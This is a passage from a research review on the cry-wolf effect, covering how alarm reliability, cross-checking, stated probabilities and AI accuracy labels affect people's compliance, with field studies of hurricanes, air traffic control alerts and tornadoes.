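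Students first practised on 100 containers without the ordering task, and a buzzer sounded whenever they made a wrong decision. They then estimated how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections the system produced. Their estimates were usually close, and the experimenters showed them the true figures anyway. Students who responded oddly during the experiment were therefore unlikely to have misjudged the alarm's reliability.

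The experiment itself had two blocks of 100 containers, with the ordering task running and the buzzer off. Without the buzzer, students couldn't find out whether the last alarm had been true. This rules out answering an alarm only if the previous one was true, a habit that can look like matching.

### An average that matches when nobody does

The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. Manzey and colleagues expected most of them to match at PPVs from 0.3 to 0.7.

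In the second block, the average response rates looked like almost ideal matching for PPVs up to 0.5. For example, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true. The response rate jumped between PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7, and students with the two most reliable systems answered nearly every alarm.

An average can fit perfectly without describing anybody. Suppose ten people hear alarms that are true 30% of the time. Six ignore them all, two answer half of them and two answer every one. The group's average response rate is

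(6 × 0% + 2 × 50% + 2 × 100%) / 10 = 30%

This equals the PPV, but nobody in the group answers 30% of alarms.

Manzey and colleagues therefore classified each student's behaviour in the second block. They called students extreme responders if they ignored at least 90% of alarms or answered at least 90%, and classed the rest as using a mixed strategy. Of the 56 students, 35 were extreme responders.

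| PPV | Students | Ignored at least 90% | Mixed | Answered at least 90% | Average response rate of mixers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 84% (at 0.7) |

(The paper gives the totals, and its statistical tests imply how the mixers divided among the three lowest PPVs.)

The real groups closely resembled the made-up one. If the students who ignored nearly all alarms had ignored every one, the group averages calculated from the table would be 15%, 30% and 47% at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.1, the one student who answered every alarm accounted for about half of the group's average.

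The total of 35 extreme responders somewhat overstates the evidence against matching. Someone who matched perfectly would ignore 90% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and respond to 90% at a PPV of 0.9, and so would count as an extreme responder at both. Matching and extreme responding can be distinguished only at the three middle PPVs, where about half of the 34 students were extreme responders. That is still far more than the roughly one in ten that Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995.

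### What the mixers were doing

The 21 students with a mixed strategy answered some alarms and ignored others, as matching requires, but they answered more than matching predicts. Their average response rates were 10 to 17 percentage points above the PPV in all four groups for which the paper gives a figure. According to Manzey and colleagues, the 1995 participants had also tended to answer more alarms than matching predicts.

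Some of this excess comes from the definition of a mixer. At a PPV of 0.1, students had to answer more than 10% of alarms to count as mixers, so their average had to exceed the PPV. The excess at 0.7 is more convincing because the definition excluded anyone who answered 90% or more, which lowered the mixers' average.

The difference between the mixers' average and the PPV was statistically significant at every PPV tested except 0.3. The result at 0.3 is very weak evidence of matching, because it rests on five people whose response rates varied widely and is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 17% to 77%.

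Mixing greatly lowered these five students' expected scores. In a block with about 47 alarms, someone who ignored them all would expect to score about 38 points on those alarms, while someone who answered a random 47% would expect about 2. That difference equals the points for 24 correct orders.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that mixers were reluctant to ignore alarms completely and compromised between the alarms and their other work. This is plausible, since three students went further and answered every alarm even though at least half were false. But the researchers didn't ask students for their reasons, so we can't tell whether mixers felt this reluctance or mistakenly believed they could guess which alarms were true.

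Extreme responding doesn't prove that people worked out the odds, either. At PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, a student who simply followed the system would have answered every alarm, which was also the best-scoring response to alarms. The green lights in the 0.9 group provide a better test. In that group, 59% of the containers with a green light were faulty, so students should have reworked those too, but only two of the ten reworked more than 90% of them. The students who ignored nearly all alarms at 0.1 and 0.3 are stronger evidence of a threshold, because they had to go against the system's alarms.

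Practice also made the group averages more extreme, widening the differences between groups from the first block to the second, although students received no new information about the alarms. A longer experiment might therefore find less mixing than a shorter one.

### When people could check an alarm

Operators outside the laboratory can often look at a gauge or a camera before acting. In the second experiment, 80 other students had the same jobs and alarms, but could also click a "check" button. Two seconds after clicking, they saw a heat image of the container that always showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds in total, during which they couldn't work on orders.

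Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most often at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm leaves the most doubt. Nine alarms in ten are false at 0.1 and true at 0.9, so a check rarely changes the decision at either level. They therefore expected students to ignore most alarms at 0.1 and answer most at 0.9 without checking.

They were right only about the reliable alarms. At a PPV of 0.9, students most often answered without checking. At every lower PPV, they mostly checked, and at 0.1 and 0.3 they kept checking almost all alarms even though they repeatedly found them to be false. In the experiment where students could not check, 12 of the 23 at these two PPVs had ignored nearly every alarm. When students could check, none of the 32 did so, and only two ignored more than half in the second block.

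As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. The students with reliable alarms trusted them enough to skip the check, so they reworked some good containers.

Manzey and colleagues called the frequent checks at low PPVs "over-checking", because they took time away from orders. A rough calculation supports that label only for the least reliable alarms. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, students sent about 14 fewer correct orders per block than their counterparts in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. At a PPV of 0.3, students would have been right 70% of the time if they had ignored every alarm. They were right 95% of the time, which gained them about 47 points over a block, clearly more than they lost on orders. At 0.1, they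 could have been right 90% of the time without checking anything, and they gained only about 13 points, less than they lost. These figures are approximate because the calculation compares different people in different experiments.

The difference between 0.1 and 0.9 is harder to explain by points. A student who answered every alarm at 0.9 would be wrong one time in ten, as would a student who ignored every alarm at 0.1, and the penalty was the same. Yet many students accepted that risk at 0.9 and very few did at 0.1. They may have felt that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than reworking a good container, despite the equal penalty. Wiczorek and Meyer's students similarly re-checked more when the story was about cancer.

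Manzey and colleagues also proposed that people may find a mistake easier to accept if they made it by following a machine's advice. They linked this to "action bias", a preference for acting over doing nothing, which other researchers had found in football goalkeepers facing penalty kicks. Both explanations predict more checks at 0.1 than at 0.9, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

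### When checks took longer or students had more to do

Cross-checking would do little to remedy the cry-wolf effect if people stopped doing it as soon as it became inconvenient. In the third experiment, 60 students had to check both temperature and pressure to find out whether a container was faulty, which took about 14 seconds instead of eight.

Students checked slightly less often than in the second experiment, and the decline didn't differ measurably between PPVs. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. The extra effort affected their checks of green lights more than their checks of alarms.

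The fourth experiment used the eight-second check again but gave another 60 students a third job, which was to open and close valves in the right order to replace the coolant in pairs of tanks. This took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. This time the students with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%.

The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each group.

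| PPV | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and a third job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Check | Check | Answer without checking |
| 0.9 | Answer without checking | Answer without checking | Answer without checking |

The last column fits the calculation in the previous section, where checking is worthwhile only in a middle range of probabilities, and that range narrows as the loss from checking grows. At a PPV of 0.1, a check saved a student from a four-point mistake one time in ten, so it was worth 0.4 points on average compared with ignoring the alarm. Eight seconds away from the coolant could lose the student as much as 1.5 points. The cry-wolf effect returned at a PPV where ignoring alarms made sense. But students with the third job checked alarms more often at a PPV of 0.3 than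 at 0.7, although a check was worth the same to both groups.

It is less clear why longer checks made so little difference. They also took more time, so they should have pushed students at 0.1 towards ignoring alarms. The averages did move slightly in that direction, but with 12 students per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Or people may notice a third job that is constantly waiting for them but not a few extra seconds on each check.

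Students with the third job also trusted green lights more. In the second experiment, students checked almost no green lights at an NPV of 0.98, but about 40% of them at 0.93. With the third job, that share rose only to about 9%. Manzey and colleagues concluded from the second experiment that even a few misses can undermine reliance, perhaps more than false alarms undermine compliance.

The design can't support that conclusion. The experimenters changed only the base rate, so the group with more misses also had more reliable alarms and more than three times as many faulty containers. Students may have checked green lights because faults were common rather than because the system had missed some. For the same reason, the experiments are limited evidence that compliance depends only on false alarms and reliance only on misses. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't designed the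 experiments to test this.

### What survives of the 1995 result

People respond less often as alarms become less reliable. Manzey and colleagues found this in all four experiments, at least for responses made without checking the alarm first. A substantial minority also answer some alarms and ignore others when they have no way to tell them apart, which a strict threshold rule can't explain. But the results contradict the claim that about nine in ten people match their response rate to the PPV. About half the students at the middle PPVs used an all-or-nothing policy, and most of the rest answered more alarms than matching predicts.

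Bliss's 2003 review had already found that extreme responding was much more common among participants who couldn't check alarms (up to 52%) than among those who could. Two groups in the first 2014 experiment had PPVs within the review's range, and 11 or 12 of the 23 people in them were extreme responders, close to Bliss's upper figure. The review did not cover PPVs below 0.5, where Manzey and colleagues found most of the people who ignored nearly every alarm.

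The comparison with 1995 isn't exact. Bliss and colleagues described their extreme responders as using an "all-or-none" strategy, which may be a stricter standard than the 90% cut-off used in 2014. If so, a student who ignored 92% of alarms would count as extreme in 2014 but might have counted as a matcher in 1995. The Berlin students had also practised with a buzzer, seen the system's exact error figures and earned money for their points, all of which could have encouraged them to adopt the policy that paid best.

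Later experiments with the same plant have given mixed results. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used a more accurate detector whose alarms had a PPV of 0.43. Students could not check the alarms, and both kinds of mistake again carried the same penalty. The best policy was to ignore all 68 alarms, and matching would have meant answering 29. Students answered 38 on average, or 56%. In an earlier experiment with the same PPV, students answered about 70%, and Wiczorek and colleagues could not explain the difference. Similar students facing equally reliable alarms differed by about 14 percentage points, so the PPV alone doesn't predict response rates very precisely.

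These are group averages, so they can't show how many individuals matched. Later work in the same laboratory did classify individuals, again without checks. Someone who matched would have mixed their responses both when 43% of alarms were true and when 69% were. Most people did mix at 43%, but everyone answered nearly every alarm at 69%. Mixing therefore seems common just below the threshold and rare above it.

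The number of people who ignore alarms also depends on the payoffs. Manzey and colleagues penalized a missed fault no more than a needless rework, and acknowledged that this might explain why so many students ignored moderately reliable alarms. Ignoring such alarms in a power plant or an aircraft could be disastrous. They recommended that operators who can't check an alarm in these settings be required to respond every time, as airline pilots usually are when their collision-avoidance system sounds.

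Their students could also respond with a single click, which probably made them more willing to answer reliable alarms than people whose response takes real work. The check always gave the right answer within seconds. Hawaii residents who tried to confirm the missile alert had no check that dependable, and Manzey and colleagues did not establish how accurate a check has to be before people use it instead of ignoring the alarm.

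## Telling people how reliable a warning is: experiments from 1996 to the 2020s

Before their experiment began, Manzey and colleagues showed students exactly how often the alarm would be right. Residents who hear a siren usually have to judge this from the alarms they remember, which may be too few to give a good estimate. An agency could instead publish its overall record ("40% of our alarms have been true") or give a probability for each warning ("a 70% chance of freezing tonight"), which, unlike the overall record, helps people tell a strong warning from a weak one.

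### Learning the odds from experience or from a description

People who read the odds often choose differently from people who learn the same odds from experience. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews the experiments on this difference. In the description version, a person reads the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles and chooses once. In the experience versions, the person learns what two unlabelled buttons on a screen pay by pressing them. Some experiments allow free practice before a single choice that counts. In others, every press counts, and people see either the payoff of the button they pressed or the payoffs of both.

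In every version where people learned the odds from experience, they acted as if rare outcomes, such as those with a 10% chance, mattered less than their probability warranted, while people who read descriptions of the odds acted as if rare outcomes mattered more than warranted.

Small samples explain part of the gap. People with free practice typically stopped after 11 to 19 presses, so many had seen the rare outcome too few times or not at all. The same would happen with alarms. Suppose 10% of a siren's alarms are true and each resident has heard 15 alarms. About 21% of residents will have heard no true alarms, and another 34% will have heard only one. More than half will therefore have experienced a worse record than the real one, and publishing the real figure would give them a reason to take the siren more seriously.

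However, the gap remained even when people saw the payoffs of both buttons a hundred times. People's estimates of how often the rare outcome had occurred were about right or slightly too high, so miscounting alone doesn't explain the gap. In a competition to predict choices from experience, all the leading models were based on the assumption that people recall only about five earlier results. If a siren is right 10% of the time, someone who recalls five of its alarms has a 59% chance of recalling no true ones. Researchers still disagree about the causes of the gap. In the first study, people gave recent results extra weight, but later studies found little or no such effect.

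If these results carry over to alarms, the effect of publishing a reliability figure should depend on which outcome is rare. When nearly all alarms are false, people who rely on experience should respond too little, so an accurate figure should raise their response. When nearly all alarms are true, false alarms are the rare outcome, and the figure should make people trust the system slightly less. The gambling experiments are less informative about alarms that are true about half the time.

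People also combine what they read with what they have experienced. In one experiment, people who answered the same described problem repeatedly, with feedback, moved closer to weighting outcomes by their true probabilities. Hertwig and Erev cite evidence that a warning has more impact if it comes before people have taken a risk safely than if it comes afterwards. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev summarises the attitude that feedback tends to produce as "it won't happen to me". Many Israeli drivers, for example, bought a car radio with a detachable panel to deter thieves but stopped detaching it within a year.

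### Information about the system and about each alarm

In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity and Alarm System*, Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996) had 100 undergraduates do a continuous tracking task while answering alarms on a computer. Some had real-time information about whether each alarm was valid, and some learned in advance how reliable the whole system was.

Students who had information about each alarm responded less often than those without it, but more appropriately. Students who knew the system's reliability in advance responded more often than those who didn't.

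Fewer responses can be a good result, because an operator who knows which alarms are false can skip them. Operators can't use a reliability figure for the whole system to pick out false alarms, since it applies equally to every alarm. It can only make them more or less willing to respond in general, and more responses are an improvement only if the alarms are reliable enough to justify them. The students in Bliss's 1995 experiment answered more alarms after hearing a false claim that the system was reliable, so a higher response rate doesn't by itself show that people used the information well.

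### The road-salting experiment

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) compared two ways to make people follow warnings: issuing fewer false alarms and stating the probability of the danger. Students played the manager of a company that salts roads against ice. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

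LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in more detail. The analysis included 354 students, who each used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt on each of 60 nights. All but a control group also received a computer's recommendation. LeClerc varied the number of false alarms by changing the chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salting.

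| Computer recommends salt from | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Share true (PPV) | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 32% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 36% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 40% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 47% | 11 |

At each level, some students also saw the probability of freezing.

Students whose computer used a 10% threshold for recommending salt followed its advice less, trusted it less and made more expensive decisions than those whose computer used a 20% threshold. According to Insurance Journal, LeClerc and Joslyn considered this a moderate cry-wolf effect. But the 11 extra recommendations at the 10% threshold came on nights when salting wasn't worth the money, and nine were false alarms, so students who ignored some of the computer's recommendations may have been using good judgment as well as losing trust.

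Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, the kind of change Roulston and Smith had proposed for weather warnings, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. This is weak evidence that false alarms don't matter, because the PPV rose only from 36% to 40%. A student who followed recommendations at a rate equal to the PPV would have followed only four more in every hundred, and a comparison of 73 students could easily miss a change that small.

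Students trusted the forecasts about as much at the 40% threshold as at 30%, but they followed the computer's advice less. LeClerc's compliance score counted both advice to salt and advice not to salt, combining what earlier sections called compliance and reliance, so we can't tell from the score which kind of advice students followed less. They had good reason to doubt advice not to salt, because the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights at the 40% threshold.

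Stating the probability helped more than changing the threshold. The table shows the average cost a student's decisions would produce in the long run. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the computer no more often than people who hadn't seen its advice.

| What students received | Expected cost per night | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,084 | not applicable |
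| Advice, 20% threshold | $1,050 | 1.11 |
| Advice, 30% threshold | $1,033 | 1.10 |
| Advice, 20% threshold, and probability | $991 | 1.20 |

The lowest possible cost was $920, so adding the probability removed about 45% of the avoidable cost that remained with the 20% advice. Average trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but this difference could be due to chance.

Students may have complied more without trusting the computer more. A student who saw the probability and salted whenever it reached 20% would have agreed every time with the computer that advised salting at 20%, even without looking at its advice. This hardly matters to an agency that wants people to salt their roads, but it makes the result weaker evidence that probabilities restore a source's credibility.

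Telling people the probability of a hazard can also discourage them from protecting themselves. In an earlier road-salting experiment in LeClerc's dissertation, the penalty for not salting before a freeze was six times the cost of salt, so salting was worthwhile from a 17% chance of freezing. Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions overall than those who saw only a temperature. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, they salted less often than the temperature-only group, probably because a chance of about one in five looked too small to act on.

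### Advice, probabilities or both

Bolton and Katok's game shows more clearly when giving people a probability makes them more or less likely to protect themselves. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay either 75 or 25 tokens, depending on their group, to protect against a possible loss of 100. At each price, one group of 30 students received no forecast, and three other groups of 30 received the probability of a loss, a recommendation, or both.

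The table shows how often students bought protection when it was worth buying. Expensive protection was worth buying at probabilities above 75%, and cheap protection at probabilities above 25%.

| Forecast | Protection cost 75 | Protection cost 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 70% |
| Probability | 88% | 78% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 87% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

When protection was expensive, students who saw the probability protected themselves far more often than those who received only a recommendation, but when it was cheap, they did so less often. Giving students both came fairly close to the better result at either cost, so an agency that doesn't know what protection costs people would risk less by stating the probability alongside its advice.

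Bolton and Katok explained the reversal by what students would have done without a forecast. Most students with expensive protection would have taken the risk, so following a warning meant changing their behaviour. Most of those with cheap protection would have bought it anyway, so a warning only confirmed their plan. Recommendations worked best for confirming the usual choice, and probabilities worked best for changing it. Forecasts that called for taking the risk showed the same pattern. With cheap protection, where taking the risk was the unusual choice, students took it on 94% of suitable rounds if they saw the probability and on 68% if they received only advice.

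Another possible explanation is that students who saw probabilities set their thresholds too close to 50%. If the probabilities were spread evenly and misplaced thresholds caused all the mistakes of buying too early or too late, the average student started buying cheap protection at about 40% instead of 25%, and expensive protection at about 64% instead of 75%. Botzer's students also adjusted too little when the penalties changed. Thresholds too close to 50% could explain why a 30% probability discourages people from buying even cheap protection.

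Past errors also reduced compliance less when students saw the probability, as described earlier. Bolton and Katok's second study estimated how much explaining the method could help. Each past error reduced the odds that students followed advice to buy protection by about 8% when they received neither the probability nor an explanation, 5% with only the explanation, 2.5% with only the probability, and 5% with both.

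An explanation may therefore make errors somewhat less damaging, but it was a poor substitute for the probability. Students learned from it that all the advice followed a sensible rule, but not whether a particular recommendation was based on a 76% or a 99% chance of a loss.

### Nine seasons of good or bad forecasts

A stated probability might lose its effect if the source keeps getting its probabilities wrong. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) tested this in the online experiment mentioned earlier, with 2,000 UK residents recruited in 2020. Participants started each simulated season with 500 points, all of which they could lose to extreme weather. They saw a forecast probability, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and stated the most they would pay for full protection.

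Participants didn't know how accurate their forecasts were, but saw after each season whether the weather had been extreme. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate probabilities. Another received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and 48% of its seasons ended in a false alarm, compared with 13% in the accurate group. A third received forecasts that often understated the danger, and 47% of its seasons were extreme without a warning. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared how much each group offered to pay.

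| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Warnings that were true | Forecasts without a warning that were right | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 75% | 73% | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 18% | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 19% | 45% | 349 | 202 |

After a warning, people accustomed to false alarms offered 25 points less than the group that had received accurate warnings. This is a small cry-wolf effect (*d* = −0.20, where *d* is the difference divided by the typical spread between people).

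The effect was also much smaller than it would have been if people had relied only on their forecaster's record. Someone who cares only about average earnings should offer 500 points multiplied by the chance of extreme weather. If people had estimated that chance from the share of past warnings that were true, they would have offered about 373 points in the accurate group and 211 in the group used to false alarms. The actual difference between the groups' offers was about 15% of that gap. People apparently kept using the stated probability even after nine seasons in which it had often been badly wrong.

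Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that changes in the stated probability had effect sizes from 0.2 to 1.09, mostly larger than those of the forecaster's record. People who were used to false alarms responded to a higher stated probability about as strongly as people who had received accurate forecasts. They offered less at each level, but still offered more at 85% than at 60%.

Without a warning, people used to forecasts that missed events offered 32 points more for protection than the accurate group (*d* = 0.23). After a warning, they offered 19 points more (*d* = 0.15), although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had predicted that they would offer less. The researchers suggest that these participants had concluded that the forecasts generally understated the danger. The participants were also less attentive to the exact probability in a warning, so they may have offered too much for protection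 when the stated risk was relatively low.

The result for warnings is especially hard to explain by matching, because only about one in five of the warnings this group had heard were true, yet its members offered the most after a warning. But they had heard an average of only one or two warnings in nine seasons, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the warnings were. The finding that false alarms didn't change offers when there was no warning has the same problem, since people in the false-alarm group had seen only one or two forecasts without a warning, most of which were wrong.

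In an unplanned analysis, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also examined whether early or late errors mattered more. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as false alarms in seasons seven to nine, which is good evidence that people don't react only to the latest false alarm. The researchers concluded that trust in a warning isn't regained once it is lost, but the result doesn't show that the damage is permanent. Someone who kept an exact count of true and false warnings would also give every false alarm equal weight, and would regain trust as true warnings accumulated. Unlike false alarms, recent missed events affected offers without a warning more than early ones did.

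### Accuracy labels on AI advice

Since 2024, several experiments have tested how people respond when they learn how accurate an AI adviser is. The AI mostly answers questions rather than giving warnings, but as with warnings, people have to decide how far to trust a source that is sometimes wrong.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants earned money for identifying the honest one. After guessing in five transcripts, they saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right in 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants learned its accuracy.

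People who didn't know the 20% adviser's accuracy followed it often enough to do significantly worse than they had on their own. Telling people the accuracy prevented this loss. It also made them rely less on the 40% adviser, but had little effect on how much they relied on the 60% adviser, which improved their results either way.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. Participants overestimated the two weaker advisers and were about right on the best one, which explains why disclosing accuracy made a difference only for the weaker ones. The participants who judged the 20% adviser also had harder transcripts, so comparing different advisers is less reliable than comparing people who did and didn't know the same adviser's accuracy.

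People may rely on a good adviser less than they should, even when they are given an accurate and favourable figure for its reliability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own. After learning that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time and seeing its answers, they got 49.8% right. Explanations of the answers brought no further gain. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, participants would have scored about 76% by always adopting its answers, and about what they actually scored by adopting them on a random third of the questions.

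### When a figure raises compliance and when it lowers it

Bhattacharya's results suggest that a reliability figure should increase trust if it is higher than people expected and reduce trust if it is lower. Whether it also changes how people act depends on their response threshold. The table gives four examples of people who learn that 30% of a siren's alarms are true.

| Earlier estimate | Response threshold | Trust in the siren | What the person does |
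|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Rises | Starts responding |
| 5% | 50% | Rises | Still doesn't respond |
| 80% | 20% | Falls | Still responds |
| 80% | 50% | Falls | Stops responding |

Publishing a mediocre record can therefore increase compliance if residents have become too cynical about an agency's alarms, but will probably reduce it if they assume that every alarm is true. Lower compliance can be an improvement, as it was for people who stopped following the 20% adviser. It is harmful if people require too high a probability before they act, as students seem to have done when they saw a 20% chance of freezing and left the roads unsalted.

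The rule applies most simply when one reliability figure covers all of a source's warnings. Giving a probability with each warning can raise responses to strong warnings and lower responses to weak ones. It also makes a false alarm contradict the forecast less, since a forecaster who gives a 70% chance should expect nothing to happen three times in ten. This second benefit appears only after several warnings, so an experiment with a single warning could find that a probability lowers compliance even if it would help preserve trust over the following years.

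More information can also change how much people rely on an adviser without helping them recognise its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its advice would have been right just as often. When given more detailed advice and explanations, people correctly accepted or rejected the AI's advice 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8%. They improved by following the AI more often, and became no better at telling good advice from bad.

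Disclaimers and displays of uncertainty mostly make people rely less on advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another team's experiment, in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated numbers from images with a language model's help. Adding a permanent disclaimer, or highlighting words the model was uncertain about, reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. Neither generally helped people decide when to follow the model, and some participants became more confident after deciding badly. A label that makes people doubt all advice will prevent some mistakes but also lead them to reject good advice.

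Information about individual answers or particular weaknesses looks somewhat more promising. In an experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), stating the AI's confidence raised the odds that people would follow its advice by about 36%. When the advice was correct, a description of the AI's strengths and weaknesses raised compliance the most. When the advice was wrong, people who read the description followed the advice slightly less than people who saw only the confidence, but this difference could be due to chance. This partly resembles the 1996 result, where information about each alarm made students' responses more appropriate.

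### When people never find out who was right

People can compare a published figure with their own experience only if they learn whether earlier warnings or advice were correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when they don't. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Over the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much this record affected the assistant's ability to persuade.

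With feedback after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the right assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. That difference was not statistically reliable, but people clearly had not noticed that the wrong assistant was always wrong, even after discussing four questions with it at length.

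Feedback worked mainly by reducing trust in bad assistants. People relied heavily on the AI from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw it make mistakes, so a good record could increase their trust only slightly. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people trusted AI advisers more than human advisers (83% compared with 65%), and that a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones.

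These participants received feedback within minutes. When a danger may take years to appear, people can't learn this way how reliable the source's warnings are, and may have to accept the source's own figure. If they already doubt the source, they may doubt its figure too.

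## Field tests with air traffic controllers, hurricanes and tornadoes, 1998 to the present

Participants in the laboratory experiments lost points or a few dollars when they ignored a true alarm. Someone who ignores a tornado warning can die, so people in real danger might tolerate many more false alarms. Researchers have looked for the cry-wolf effect among such people, but they can't assign false alarms at random. They have to compare places, storms or people that also differ in other ways, and their results conflict.

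### Two hurricane evacuations in South Carolina

In 1996, forecasts showed Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran heading for South Carolina. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter began a survey less than two weeks after Fran, described in *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998). They interviewed shoppers outside large stores, including 271 people in the South Carolina resorts of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

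Of the respondents, 42% said they had left for Bertha, which turned out to be a false alarm, and 60% said they had left for Fran, the later storm. The increase doesn't prove that the false alarm put nobody off, because Fran was also the stronger storm and even more people might have left if Bertha had never threatened them.

About 76% of people made the same choice for both storms. If these percentages all describe the same people, about 39% left for both storms, 37% stayed for both, 21% left only for Fran and 3% left only for Bertha. More than nine in ten of those who had evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha therefore evacuated again for Fran. On Breznitz's account, these people had the most reason to feel foolish and should have been the most reluctant to leave.

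Dow and Cutter also asked what people would do if another hurricane approached. About a third would leave, 48% said it depended, and 21% would stay. The most common reason for staying was that people thought their homes were safe, and only a few mentioned earlier false alarms. Of those who would stay, 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran, so a wasted evacuation can't explain their plan to stay.

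Dow concluded that crying wolf played only a minor role in people's decisions, but also reported that officials had lost credibility. Between 15% and 18% of people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6–8% for the governor's office. Nobody had interviewed these residents before Bertha, so the governor's low rating may have had nothing to do with the false alarms. People can also distrust officials and still evacuate if they follow the storm themselves. Of those who said their next evacuation decision would depend on the circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders, while others mentioned the storm's strength and path.

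### Collision alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers hear many more alarms than coastal residents do. Their computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks from around the time of 495 alerts and found that 45% were false overall, with a range from 28% to 58%.

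Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at those centres ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. Non-response can rise with false alerts even without a cry-wolf effect. A controller who ignored every false alert and answered every true one would ignore 28% of alerts at one centre and 58% at another. A controller who couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, and who responded only as often as alerts were true, would answer 72% of the true alerts at the first centre and 42% at the second.

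Controllers could tell many of the true alerts from the false ones because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper by the same researchers on nearly the same set of alerts, reports that aircraft came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common.

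The study could have missed a modest effect, because only about 270 of the alerts were true and controllers had already dealt with some of those conflicts. One sign of trouble was that controllers relied more on the system but complied less with its alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise from the flight paths.

### Deaths and injuries where false alarms are common

Residents under a tornado warning have much less information than a controller and may have only minutes to act. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the share of US tornado warnings that are false (the false alarm ratio) at 74% for the five years to January 2014.

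The false-alarm ratio varies across the country. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to study casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other influences, such as the tornado's strength, they found that people were more likely to die where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

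A later analysis of mostly different years found the same pattern. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, wanted to estimate how much money better radar would save. They analysed tornadoes from 1998 to 2017 with a model that can be simplified to

ln(expected casualties) = 0.579*F* − 0.815*W* + other terms

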